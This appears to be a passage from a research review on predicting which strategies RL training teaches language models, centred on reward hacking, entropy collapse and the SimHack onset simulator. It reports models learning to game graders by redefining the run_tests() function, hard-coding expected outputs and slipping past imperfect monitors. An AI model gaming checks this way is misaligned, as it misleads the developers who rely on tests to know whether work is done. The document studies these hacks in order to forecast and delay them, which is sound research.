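If a group contains one A answer and seven failures, A's logit rises by 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.109 at a learning rate of 1, and B's doesn't move. Two such groups in a row put A about 24% ahead of B. The feedback loop then widens the lead. When the exact equations start from 6% for A, 5% for B and 89% failures, A is twice as common as B by the time 90% of answers pass, and more than four times as common by the time 99% do. After that, the lead grows more slowly because the advantage of a passing answer shrinks towards zero as failures disappear,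 so early luck matters much more than later luck.

But a real batch contains many groups from different prompts. With 32 groups of eight, a batch would contain about 13 answers of each kind, and the two counts would typically differ by about five. If updates on one prompt shift the model's choice of strategy on all prompts, the random error per update is 5.7 times smaller than with a single group. If the model instead learns a separate choice for each prompt, A will get ahead by chance on about half the prompts and B on the rest, so the overall shares remain predictable.

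Chance most affects strategies that are missing from whole batches. With batches of 256 answers, a strategy with a base rate of one in 100,000 would first appear after about 390 updates on average. Many runs have lost most of their entropy by then.

### Honest solving against test-rewriting

When strategies earn different rewards, the one with the higher reward may not catch up if it starts out rarer. In the coding example, the average reward starts at 0.09, so the hack's logit initially rises at 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.0091 and honest solving's at 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.09) = 0.071. The log-odds of the hack against honest solving therefore fall at about 0.062 per unit of time, where one unit is one update at a learning rate of 1, and honest solving pulls further ahead despite its lower reward.

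Once failures are gone, the log-odds shift toward the hack, because honest solving now earns slightly less than the average reward and its logit falls while the hack's rises. Suppose the hack's share is 0.1% at that point, which is below the roughly 0.3% it reaches under the exact equations but possible with bad luck or a lower base rate. The log-odds then rise by about 0.0004 per unit of time, about 150 times slower than they initially fell. This speed is nearly proportional to the hack's share while the hack is rare, so the hack takes about 2,500 units of time to grow from 0.1% to half of all answers.

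Sampling makes this stage erratic. If the hack appears in 0.1% of samples, an average of only one in 125 groups of eight samples contains it. If each honest answer independently has an 80% chance of passing, the other seven all pass in about a fifth of those groups. All eight answers then get the same reward, so the group produces no update.

Geodesic simulated the same two payoffs. Under exact updates, the policy learned the hack if the two strategies started equally likely. If the hack started rare enough, the policy learned honest solving first but still moved to the hack with further training. Sampled runs from some starting points ended widely spread between the two strategies. Some starting points that led to honest solving under exact updates led to the hack in a fraction of sampled runs, because those runs drew the hack early by chance. A low base rate therefore makes a hack less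 likely to win but doesn't rule it out.

Whether collapse prevents the switch within a real training budget depends on how many training steps correspond to a unit of time in the toy model. Under the exact equations, the hack takes about 110 times as long to overtake honest solving as honest solving takes to reach 90% of answers. If a language model reached 90% honest solving in 200 steps, the switch would come after around 22,000 steps, about nine times the length of Cui and colleagues' runs. At that rate, a developer would see only honest solving. But under the natural gradient the hack overtakes far sooner, so the toy model can't show whether a real run would reach the switch. Geodesic presents the toy model as a source of intuition rather than as proof about language models, and notes that the dynamics depend on the softmax form and on having only one task.

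### Earlier theory on committing to a poor action

RL theorists described slow escapes like this before entropy collapse became a concern in language models. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied the same exact update on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities for those actions were 5%, 1% and 94%, in that order, the policy was close to the best action after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. A hundred base-model samples would contain about five of the best answer and one of the second-best in the first case, and about one and five in the second.

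Chance played no part in that result, because the updates were exact. Mei and colleagues also prove that the policy always reaches the best action eventually. Their bound on the shortfall in reward is 1/(c²t), where t is the number of updates and c is the lowest probability the policy ever gives the best action. If c is 1%, the bound is 10,000/t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound is uninformative for runs of fewer than 10,000 updates.

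Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to the worst actions. As long as some answers fail, they hold the average reward below the dominant action's reward, so the dominant action keeps a positive advantage. Its high probability turns even a small advantage into a large update. When one action dominates, the best action gains on it only if

π(best)/π(worst) ≥ (r_dominant − r_worst) / (2(r_best − r_dominant))

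With the coding payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so test-rewriting gains on a dominant honest strategy only once it is at least twice as common as failure. If test-rewriting has a probability of 0.1%, failures must fall below 0.05%. In this model, the remaining failures help the honest strategy stay dominant. Mei and Osband's modified gradient suppresses the contribution of rare failures so that the policy escapes faster, which in the coding example would also speed up the switch to test-rewriting.

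Under some algorithms, chance in sampling can permanently prevent a policy from learning the better action, rather than only delay it. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call training "committal" if it makes an action more likely whenever the policy samples it, even if the action is poor. They used the natural gradient to train a policy with two actions, worth 1 and 0, and subtracted a baseline of −1 from every reward, so that even the worthless action looked better than expected. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worthless action, with the highest rate at the largest step size. They prove that such a run has a positive probability of never sampling the better action again.

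This is weaker support for path dependence in GRPO than it first appears. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which estimates the policy's average reward. When Chung and colleagues used that average as the baseline in a three-action problem, all 15 plotted runs converged on the best action, which started with a probability of about 0.6%. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this baseline can ensure that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy.

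Convergence can still take too long to matter. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures commitment by supposing that the policy samples the same action forever and calculating how fast the total probability of all other actions shrinks. For the ordinary softmax policy gradient, it shrinks like 1/t. The expected number of times an alternative would be sampled therefore grows only like log t, so updates 1,000 to 10,000 add about as many as updates 100 to 1,000. This calculation uses no baseline. With a group-mean baseline, a group of equally rewarded answers produces no update, so in the toy model the probability of the alternatives stops shrinking but remains low.

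### How much repeated runs of language models differ

Most studies that repeat a training run compare test accuracy, and the runs often agree closely. *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate elements on a computer screen, ran GRPO three times from the same checkpoint. The random seed changed the selection of 8,000 prompts, their order and the sampled answers, but accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Some studies find more variation. Three GRPO runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of continuously running language agents, averaged 72% on one multiple-choice test, with a standard deviation of 12 points. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model twice on school mathematics, and the runs ended at 47.0% and 50.3%. One peaked at step 150 and then declined, while the other reached its best score at the last step.

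Similar accuracy doesn't show that two runs learned the same strategy. If two strategies have equal payoffs, accuracy will be the same whichever one wins, and the toy model predicts the most path dependence in this case. Answer length is a slightly better indicator. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an average length of 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. Relative to the mean, length varied much more than accuracy (12% versus less than 1%), but a longer answer need not use a different strategy.

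Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, report a collapse that resembles the feedback loop. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 mathematics problems, initially solving about 2% per attempt. Plain GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy at first, but after 500 updates the model was less likely than before training to find even one correct answer in many attempts. Kim and Barke think training reinforced a few early successes concentrated on a few problems. They averaged their results over three seeds, so the curves don't show whether each run collapsed onto the same successes.

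*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a choice between equally rewarded alternatives. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three models on survey questions to which Democrats and Republicans most often give different answers. They varied the share of training examples that reflected each party's answer and measured how often the model sided with the Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the training with three seeds. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the typical standard deviation across seeds was 0.042 for Llama, 0.033 for Qwen and 0.023 for OLMo. After supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, it was 0.025 for Llama and 0.064 for both Qwen and OLMo.

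GRPO therefore increased the spread in two of the three models, and Liu and colleagues suggest that random sampling of answers during training caused this. The spread is still far too small for seeds to have reversed the model's politics. The figures are root mean squares over eleven training mixtures, so even if all the variation in the 0.064 cases came from one mixture, that mixture's standard deviation would be about 0.21. If one run in three had flipped from one extreme to the other, the standard deviation would be 0.58. The comparison also overstates the effect of sampling, because the seeds also changed the fine-tuning stage.

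The same study shows that the starting model can matter more than the reward. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama entirely on Republican answers and then applied GRPO with each of the eleven mixtures. The model still favored Republican answers in every case, even when all the GRPO examples reflected Democratic answers. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on supplied pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At the same learning rate, DPO reversed the preference when at least 80% of the examples were Democratic. This is probably because DPO supplies the alternative answer, whereas GRPO can reinforce it only if the model samples it. The starting model, rather than early chance, locked in the preference under GRPO, and samples drawn before GRPO would have revealed this.

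### A hack that starts below one in a thousand

A coding experiment on preventing reward hacking directly tests this view with a rare hack. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, using a grader with a loophole that let the model redefine the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of answers, so about one in five batches of 256 answers would contain an attempt.

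Hacking began after about 80 to 100 steps. By step 200, the three seeds were hacking in about 79% of evaluation answers on average, which is too high for any of them to have avoided the hack. In this case, early luck didn't prevent a hack with a very low base rate from taking over. But three runs is a small sample, and a hack that takes over in 70% of runs would take over in all three about a third of the time.

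Outcomes varied much more when the researchers tried to suppress the hack with imperfect monitors. Most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with hacking in 40% to 60% of answers. Two of three runs learned to hack when the researchers removed answers flagged by another language model from training, and one of three did when they penalized answers flagged by a monitor with 90% accuracy. Results also varied widely between runs when the training instructions presented the hack as acceptable. These are the clearest signs of path dependence in this evidence, and they suggest that chance matters most when the incentives for and against hacking are close to balanced, and much less when a hack is reliably rewarded and nothing opposes it.

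The rapid takeover is hard to reconcile with the very slow switch in the toy model. One likely reason is that the toy model averages over problems. An honest payoff of 0.8 can mean that the model solves 80% of problems and never solves the rest. On the unsolved problems, honest solving gets no reward, and the log-odds of hacking over honest solving initially rise at 0.011. On the solved problems, these log-odds fall at 0.080, so the average is still −0.062. But a language model can use different strategies on different problems. It can learn to hack where it cannot solve the task, and hacking can then spread to other problems through shared parameters, even if the model has collapsed onto honest solving on easy problems.

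### Whether entropy, batch size or a KL penalty reduces the spread

If early chance decides which strategy wins, keeping more alternatives available during training should make chance matter less. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating a language-model run many times at different entropy levels, batch sizes or KL penalties and counting how often each strategy wins. Geodesic lists the distribution of behaviors across repeated runs as an open question.

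The available comparisons of entropy-preserving methods measure accuracy, and they show no clear reduction in its variation across seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained models with plain GRPO and with an entropy-guided alternative, using the same three seeds for both. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for the alternative. At 7 billion, it was 0.44 and 0.40. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested a method that gives extra credit to rare correct solutions. With this method, the chance of solving a competition problem within 256 attempts ranged from 46.7% to 52.2% over three seeds, compared with 43.3% to 47.8% for GRPO. The method improved the score in every pair of runs but did not make the runs more alike. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) found little variation across seeds on Qwen3-4B for both GRPO and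 several entropy-guided methods.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that runs with higher entropy throughout training reached higher accuracy and remained easier to train on new tasks. Its training curves average over seeds, so they would not show whether two runs learned different strategies.

Low entropy at the start of RL can instead make the outcome easier to predict, because the model has fewer alternatives and chance has less effect on which one wins. DPO makes a model more confident in its answers, so the model enters RL with less entropy. In the value-preference study, adding DPO before GRPO reduced the spread across seeds from 0.064 to 0.033 in Qwen and to 0.037 in OLMo, but increased it from 0.025 to 0.036 in Llama.

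The evidence for larger batches comes from simulations. Kim and Barke trained a small artificial policy that initially produced the best answer about 60% of the time. In one version, they drew the training samples from a different distribution, in which the best answer was extremely rare, and reweighted them so that the expected update stayed the same. Over 80% of 256 runs failed to reach 90% of the maximum reward with 16 samples per batch, compared with 5.5% with 256 samples. When the policy learned from its own samples, every run succeeded at every batch size. Larger batches therefore help when a good answer is rarely sampled but make little difference when it is common.

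The argument about a KL penalty is purely mathematical. If two strategies have equal payoffs, the penalized optimum keeps their original ratio, so a long enough run would erase any lead due to luck. In the toy model, when the strategies are almost evenly split and failures are gone, the penalty reduces such a lead by nearly two-thirds in 2/β units of time. This takes 40 units at β = 0.05 but 2,000 at β = 0.001, so a light penalty may act too slowly to matter.

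An entropy bonus, which adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward, changes the optimal policy. Mei and colleagues show that each action's probability becomes proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's reward, regardless of where the policy started. They also propose training with the bonus first and then removing it, so that the best action is at least as likely as any other when ordinary training begins. Both results assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every action. A language model's bonus usually applies to tokens, so it can keep wording varied even as a rare strategy disappears.

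If a method does preserve strategies, the best forecast should also change. Early luck would matter less, but a higher-reward strategy would have more time to overtake a more common one. In the coding example, this shifts the forecast from honest solving towards rewriting the tests. Entropy-preserving training could therefore make repeated runs agree more often because more of them would learn to rewrite the tests.

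## The view that a forecast needs a model of the training run

Early luck can change how one run ends, but the results of many runs taken together can still be predictable. In Geodesic's toy model, for example, the spread of outcomes depended on the training settings. A third view of strategy forecasts therefore treats a forecast as a probability distribution over the outcomes of runs. On this view, estimating the distribution requires both base-model samples and a model of how the training recipe turns samples into updates. That model has to reproduce entropy collapse, among other effects.

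Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) make the most developed forecast of this kind in *SimHack*. Their simulator predicts when a reward hack will reach half of rollouts in a programming run that has not yet started. They argue that forecasts are useful even for hacks developers can already detect, because loopholes are hard to close in complex environments and a model may learn to hide a hack that training penalizes. With a forecast, a developer can compare training recipes before paying for a run.

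### How SimHack simulates a run

Real training changes billions of parameters, while SimHack tracks three probabilities for each training prompt: that an answer is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is neither. Their starting values come from base-model samples. For the main experiments, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers, which is twenty times as many as a standard 200-step run samples.

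At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the recipe schedules next and draws a group of answers for each one from its three probabilities. A rare hack may or may not turn up in the group, just as in real training. SimHack then updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch:

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) ⊙ S_t + β(B_t)

S_t is the table of probabilities at step t, with a row for each prompt and a column for each kind of answer. B_t is the sampled batch, recorded as counts of each kind of answer for each prompt. α(B_t) is a table of multipliers and β(B_t) is a table of amounts to add, and both depend on the batch. ⊙ means that each entry of S_t has its own multiplier, and ∝ means that each row is finally rescaled to add up to one.

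Suppose a prompt starts with 19% correct answers, 1% hacks and 80% other answers, and the batch multiplies the hack entry by 1.5 and then adds 0.01, leaving the other two entries unchanged. The new entries are 0.19, 0.025 and 0.80, which rescale to 18.7%, 2.5% and 78.8%. The added term allows a hack rewarded on one prompt to appear on another where the base model never used it, which multiplication alone could not do because zero times any multiplier is still zero.

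The multiply-and-add form comes from *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), which predicted how a model's loss on a test example changes as training passes through a given sequence of examples. In this form, the final loss depends on the order of the examples. If one example halves a loss of 100 and the next subtracts 10, the loss ends at 40, but in the reverse order it ends at 45. *Simfluence* could take the sequence as given, but in RL the training data are the model's own answers, so SimHack has to draw them at random.

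The working version of SimHack applies the update to log-odds. Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of hacking on a prompt, relative to other answers, since the start. Leaving out a smoothing term,

Δ_{t+1} = (1 + ηA_t)·Δ_t + ηb_t

where η follows the recipe's learning rate, and A_t and b_t do the work of α and β. The log-odds scale helps explain why a recipe can matter more than a base rate. For hacking to reach half of all answers, its log-odds against everything else must rise by 4.6 from a base rate of 1%, and by 6.9 from 0.1%. A hack that is ten times rarer therefore has only half as far again to go.

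A_t and b_t depend on how the sampled answers scored. SimHack weights each correct or hacking answer by its reward relative to its group, as GRPO does. Learned vectors determine how strongly an answer to one prompt affects each kind of answer on every other prompt. They take far fewer numbers than storing a separate effect for every pair, which would take nearly four million. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group has no effect, so the simulator reproduces the loss of training signal that comes with collapse, although it doesn't track entropy.

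Deng and colleagues fit the vectors to a few completed reference runs, choosing the values that make the observed shares of each kind of answer at each step most likely. They then keep the vectors fixed, insert the target model's starting probabilities, and run the simulation 100 times with the target recipe. The 100 onsets form the forecast.

### How accurate the onset forecasts are

The dataset contains 325 GRPO runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It covers 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours to collect. In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentions that a function, run_tests(), will check the answer, and the model can write its own lenient version of it. *Steering RL Training*, the experiment in which a hack grew from 0.09% of answers, used the same loophole. The other 20 runs use a "lazy" loophole, in which an answer earns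 full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast onset in the larger model under eight recipes and trained it ten times with each. For comparison, they used the median onset of five real runs to predict the median of the other five, and averaged the result over 100 random splits.

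| Target recipe | Error of SimHack's median onset | Error using five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
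| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual median onset of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. Deng and colleagues set a run's onset to the last step if hacking never reached half of the rollouts. This probably happened in most of the runs with the lower learning rate, which would explain the zeros for that recipe. Without it, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

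The figure for five real runs is the best available measure of how much onset varies by chance. Two sets of five runs with the same recipe have median onsets that differ by almost a quarter on average, and single runs vary more than medians do. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, the figure implies a standard deviation of around 40% of the typical onset. For a recipe with a typical onset at step 100, about a third of runs would then cross the halfway mark before step 60 or after step 140. A developer who sees no hacking by step 100 in one run therefore learns little about the next run.

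This spread also limits what the comparison can show about SimHack. Even a forecaster who knew each recipe's true median would miss the median of five new runs by about 17% on average (23.5% divided by √2). SimHack's error is smaller than that, which is probably partly due to luck, since the test had only eight recipes. The result is good evidence that the simulator predicts typical onsets well, but it can't show whether the simulator's own error is 2% or 10%.

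SimHack was less impressive on early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues scored forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, penalizing late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. SimHack's forecasts scored 0.079 and those based on the five real runs scored 0.083 (lower is better), but the real runs gave better forecasts on three of the eight recipes.

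Its main advantage is that it saves compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five real runs of each of the eight recipes would take nearly 2,000, at about 49 per run of the larger model. Counting the compute for the million base-model samples reduces the saving, but the same samples can be used for every recipe with the same starting model.

A distribution of onsets must also allow for runs that never hack. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs under an imperfect monitor never learned to hack, while others trained in the same way did. Using the last step of a non-hacking run as its onset counts it as a run that started hacking late. This is harmless for a developer with a fixed training budget, but misleading for one who might extend the run.

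### Predicting whether a run takes off

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) forecast whether RL teaches a rare strategy at all. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but about one chest in twenty has changed and needs another tool. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. The researchers controlled the base rate of timely switches exactly by changing how often the training games showed them.

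GRPO then produced nearly all-or-nothing results. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The same starting model could succeed with one group size and fail with another. When the switch was very rare to begin with, training reduced its initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

A single number, calculated before training, predicted the odds of success. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one answer switches and wins:

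D = Σᵢ r·(1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N)

Here qᵢ is the base model's probability of switching and winning on problem i, N is the group size and r is the number of times the run presents each problem. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was about 10% at D = 10, 50% at D = 35 and 90% at D = 80. For a switch that no run had learned on the standard budget, the formula predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs with four or eight times the budget would learn it, and 15 did.

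This strongly supports the third view, because it accounts for chance and recipe in one calculation. But such a calculation can depend heavily on the recipe. Plain gradient descent or a lower learning rate raised the required number of groups two- to threefold, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues left out one setting and predicted it from the others, the prediction worked for settings between those already fitted but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. SimHack did transfer from a smaller model to a larger one, though only within one model family.

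### Why more rollouts can speed up or slow down a strategy

In Deng and colleagues' runs, a higher initial hacking rate did not always mean an earlier onset of hacking, although Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found that more common hacks took over sooner in a simpler setting. Even with the same starting model, changing the training recipe could shift the onset substantially. For example, hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt.

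The reason is probably that a larger group is more likely to contain a hack. If every prompt had a hacking rate of 0.09%, a group of 16 would contain a hack 1.4% of the time and a group of 64 would contain one 5.6% of the time. With 16 prompts per step, that averages one group with a hack every four or five steps for groups of 16, and almost one per step for groups of 64. But the larger groups also use four times as many answers per step, so hacking can start at an earlier step even if it takes no fewer answers to start.

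Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues held the total number of answers fixed and found the opposite effect. With the most common version of the switch, nine of ten runs learned it with groups of 4 or 16, three of ten with groups of 64, and one of ten with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the fixed total covered only 400 problems. About 20 of those involved a changed chest, so at most about 20 groups could contain a winning switch, well below the 35 needed for even odds. When the same 400 problems were presented eight times, all ten runs learned the switch. More rollouts per prompt therefore help a rare strategy if the number of prompts stays the same, but can hurt it if they replace prompts.

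For rare strategies that are already correct, the effect of group size can even change direction. *F-GRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured how far it moved away from correct solutions that were rare in the base model. The model moved further with groups of 8 samples than with groups of 2 or 32. A plausible reason is that a medium-sized group often contains a common correct solution to reinforce but misses the rare one.

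Larger batches also slow takeovers that depend on luck alone. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) simulated GRPO with several equally correct strategies. With a batch size of 16, one strategy took over after a median of about 4,700 steps, but with a batch size of 64, none had done so by step 5,000. A forecaster therefore can't predict the direction of batch size's effect without knowing whether the strategy is rare and better rewarded or one of several equals.

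Forecasts of average reward miss this effect. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) models average reward as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring settling into place. The formula fits the reward curves of three models closely (R² of at least 0.91), and group size mainly changes the noise around the curve. This doesn't conflict with the SimHack results, because the formula reduces the policy to its expected reward, which stays the same when a model replaces honest solutions with equally rewarded hacks.

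### How prompt order changes the onset

Developers often present easy problems first because this can help a model learn. In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking began earlier with this order than with many others. They suggest this happens because the hard problems come late in training, when correct answers are scarce and compete little with a hack the model has already found.

Prime Intellect's experiments support the idea that competition between strategies matters. The company rewarded a small model for following writing instructions and, secretly, for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers by step 38 when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy in full, and by about step 50 when they were trivially easy. When the model could gradually learn to follow the instructions, it took 58 or 77 steps. An honest strategy seems to slow a hack most while that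 strategy is still improving.

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose prompt orders. They designed orders by hand, simulated them, and trained the larger model on the four that looked most promising. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four baseline orders: random, easy first, most-hacked first and most-hacked last. Before onset, the share of answers that were correct without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Some of that gain may come from the extra training that a later onset allows.

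Nearly doubling the usable length of a run without changing its problems is a large effect. Simulated and real onsets of the hack had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders. But Deng and colleagues report no real runs for the designs that SimHack ranked low. The experiment therefore shows that prompt order matters and that SimHack can rank orders, but not how much better its choices were than the designers' own guesses. The chosen orders also delay the hack without removing the reward for it, so they protect a run only if it stops before the hack begins.

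### Why rare hard-coding beat common faulty answers

The lazy loophole was the clearest case of a rarer kind of rewarded answer replacing a more common one. Before training, many of the answers that passed only the printed examples were ordinary faulty programs whose method happened to work on those examples. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. Both kinds received the full reward, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

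This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the most common rewarded strategy wins, and with the theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues, in which the larger of two equally rewarded components extends its lead. One likely explanation is that the rewards were equal only among the answers that passed. Many flawed attempts at a program fail the examples, and a model can't choose to write only the ones that happen to pass. Hard-coding almost always passes if the model copies the examples correctly. A forecaster who counts rewarded answers without counting failed attempts at the same strategy will therefore overestimate the reward for flawed attempts.

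A second explanation is transfer between prompts. Hard-coding works the same way for colouring a grid and splitting strings, but a faulty method for colouring a grid is of little use for splitting strings. *Physics of RL* explores this advantage in a mathematical toy model where a general habit of reasoning about the grader competes with task-specific skills. If the habit carries over well and helps earn reward, adding more kinds of task can make it win from a lower starting share. Measuring base rates and payoffs prompt by prompt would not reveal this advantage.

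SimHack uses the reference runs to estimate transfer, and Deng and colleagues used these estimates to find the prompts most likely to spread hacking. For the top-ranked prompt, they show an answer in which the program returns stored results for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Developers could inspect or remove such prompts before a run.

The simulator could not have predicted by itself that hard-coding would beat the faulty programs, because the choice of categories decided this before any simulation began. Deng and colleagues counted an answer as a hack only if it passed all the printed examples and none of the other tests, so partly working programs went into the "other" category. Answers in that category have no direct effect on other prompts in SimHack.

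### How far such forecasts reach

The same limit applies to any strategy the forecaster has not named. An unrecognized hack would be classed as "other" and could earn high rewards without spreading in the simulation. SimHack also groups all hacks that use the same loophole into one class. In *Steering RL Training*, models skipped the tests, checked only a few hard-coded cases, or printed the test values instead of comparing them. SimHack can forecast when these hacks together will reach half of the rollouts, but not which will be most common.

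Relying on reference runs also limits where SimHack can be used. It learns separate vectors for each prompt, so it has none for a new problem. Its forecasts apply to new orders, models and settings only within the same environment and pool of prompts. Developers must also be willing to let a smaller model hack in that environment first, and the smaller model must be capable of the hack. If only the larger model can find it, the reference runs contain no data on how it spreads.

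The evidence is also narrow. The quantitative test used only the run_tests() loophole, and every run used a Qwen3 model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalize hacking across coding problems much more readily than Qwen3 models do. Vectors fitted to Qwen3 could therefore underestimate how quickly a hack spreads in another model family. None of the eight target recipes changed the clipping limits or added an entropy bonus, so it is unknown whether SimHack would predict the effect of preserving entropy.

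Without reference runs, forecasting is difficult even after training has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with their settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. On RL reward curves, the best model's typical error was 43% smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the last observed value. The best curve-fitting method in the main comparison reduced the error by 13%. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail. Showing the forecasters related runs reduced their error on pretraining and fine-tuning loss curves by 39%, which fits the claim that much of the missing information is in how similar runs developed.

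Zhao and colleagues also found that knowledge of training can partly replace such experience. In one sweep, a code change took effect only after the observed portion of the runs. Given a description of the change, two leading models correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs, while picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right for 46% of them. A forecaster who understands a training recipe may therefore be able to predict which of two runs will perform better without simulating either, though these comparisons did not test predictions of the strategies the runs learned.

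## Does the most common or best-paid strategy in base samples win?

A developer without a simulator or reference runs can still use the two simplest forecasting rules. The base-rate rule predicts that the most common rewarded strategy will win, and the payoff rule predicts that the strategy with the highest average reward will win. An experiment can show which rule is more accurate only if the rules predict different strategies and the researchers measured each strategy's frequency and average reward before RL.

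### Answer formats in models trained from scratch

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a test in *Echo Chamber*. They trained language models from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM solutions are short Python functions that all have the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put Python code between tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are step-by-step explanations in plain language. They then applied RL on grade-school problems, rewarding a correct final answer in any format. Most runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO that estimates advantages with a second trained model instead of a group average.

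One format took over in every mixture. When the mixture contained all three datasets, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost only TinyGSM functions before it finished the first of ten passes through the problems. The model's accuracy rose fastest over the same period.

The payoff rule predicted well at this size. TinyGSM was the most accurate format before RL, and it won in four of the five mixtures of formats that Zhao and colleagues report. The base-rate rule clearly failed in one of those four, where the training data contained four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. TinyGSM won there even though the model initially used it for 28% of its answers and the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62%.

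The fifth mixture contained eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. The initial shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 won. The model ended up less accurate than the one trained on four copies, and its accuracy fell further near the end of the run. Each rule forecasts the same winner for both models, so each is right about only one of them. Best-of-n selection would predict TinyGSM only if TinyGSM were more than 2.2 times (62/28) as accurate as OpenMathInstruct1, and extra training on OpenMathInstruct1 makes that ratio harder to reach.

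| Model and solution data | Most common format before RL | Most accurate format before RL | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion parameters, all three datasets | One of the two code formats | TinyGSM | Plain language |

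Both rules failed for the larger model in the last row, where plain language won although it was the rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Plain language also beat TinyGSM, despite being less accurate, when a model of this size had seen only those two formats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in plain language. Forecasts based on smaller models may not hold for larger ones, since the 150-million-parameter model trained on the same three datasets settled on TinyGSM.

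The KL penalty affected how completely one format took over, but not which one. Results without the penalty were similar to those with the default coefficient of 0.001. At 0.01, PPO still favored TinyGSM, but some plain-language answers remained, and the chance of finding a correct answer in 64 attempts no longer fell. Under GRPO, TinyGSM took over even at 0.01, probably because the software applied the penalty in a different place.

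Zhao and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so luck could explain why four and eight copies gave different winners. GRPO runs from the same two models produced the same winners as PPO, so luck during RL is less likely, but luck in pretraining is still possible. GRPO was also less stable than PPO. In its three-dataset run, plain language was gaining until the model switched abruptly to TinyGSM, and accuracy dropped during the switch. Extrapolating from the first part of that run would have given the wrong format.

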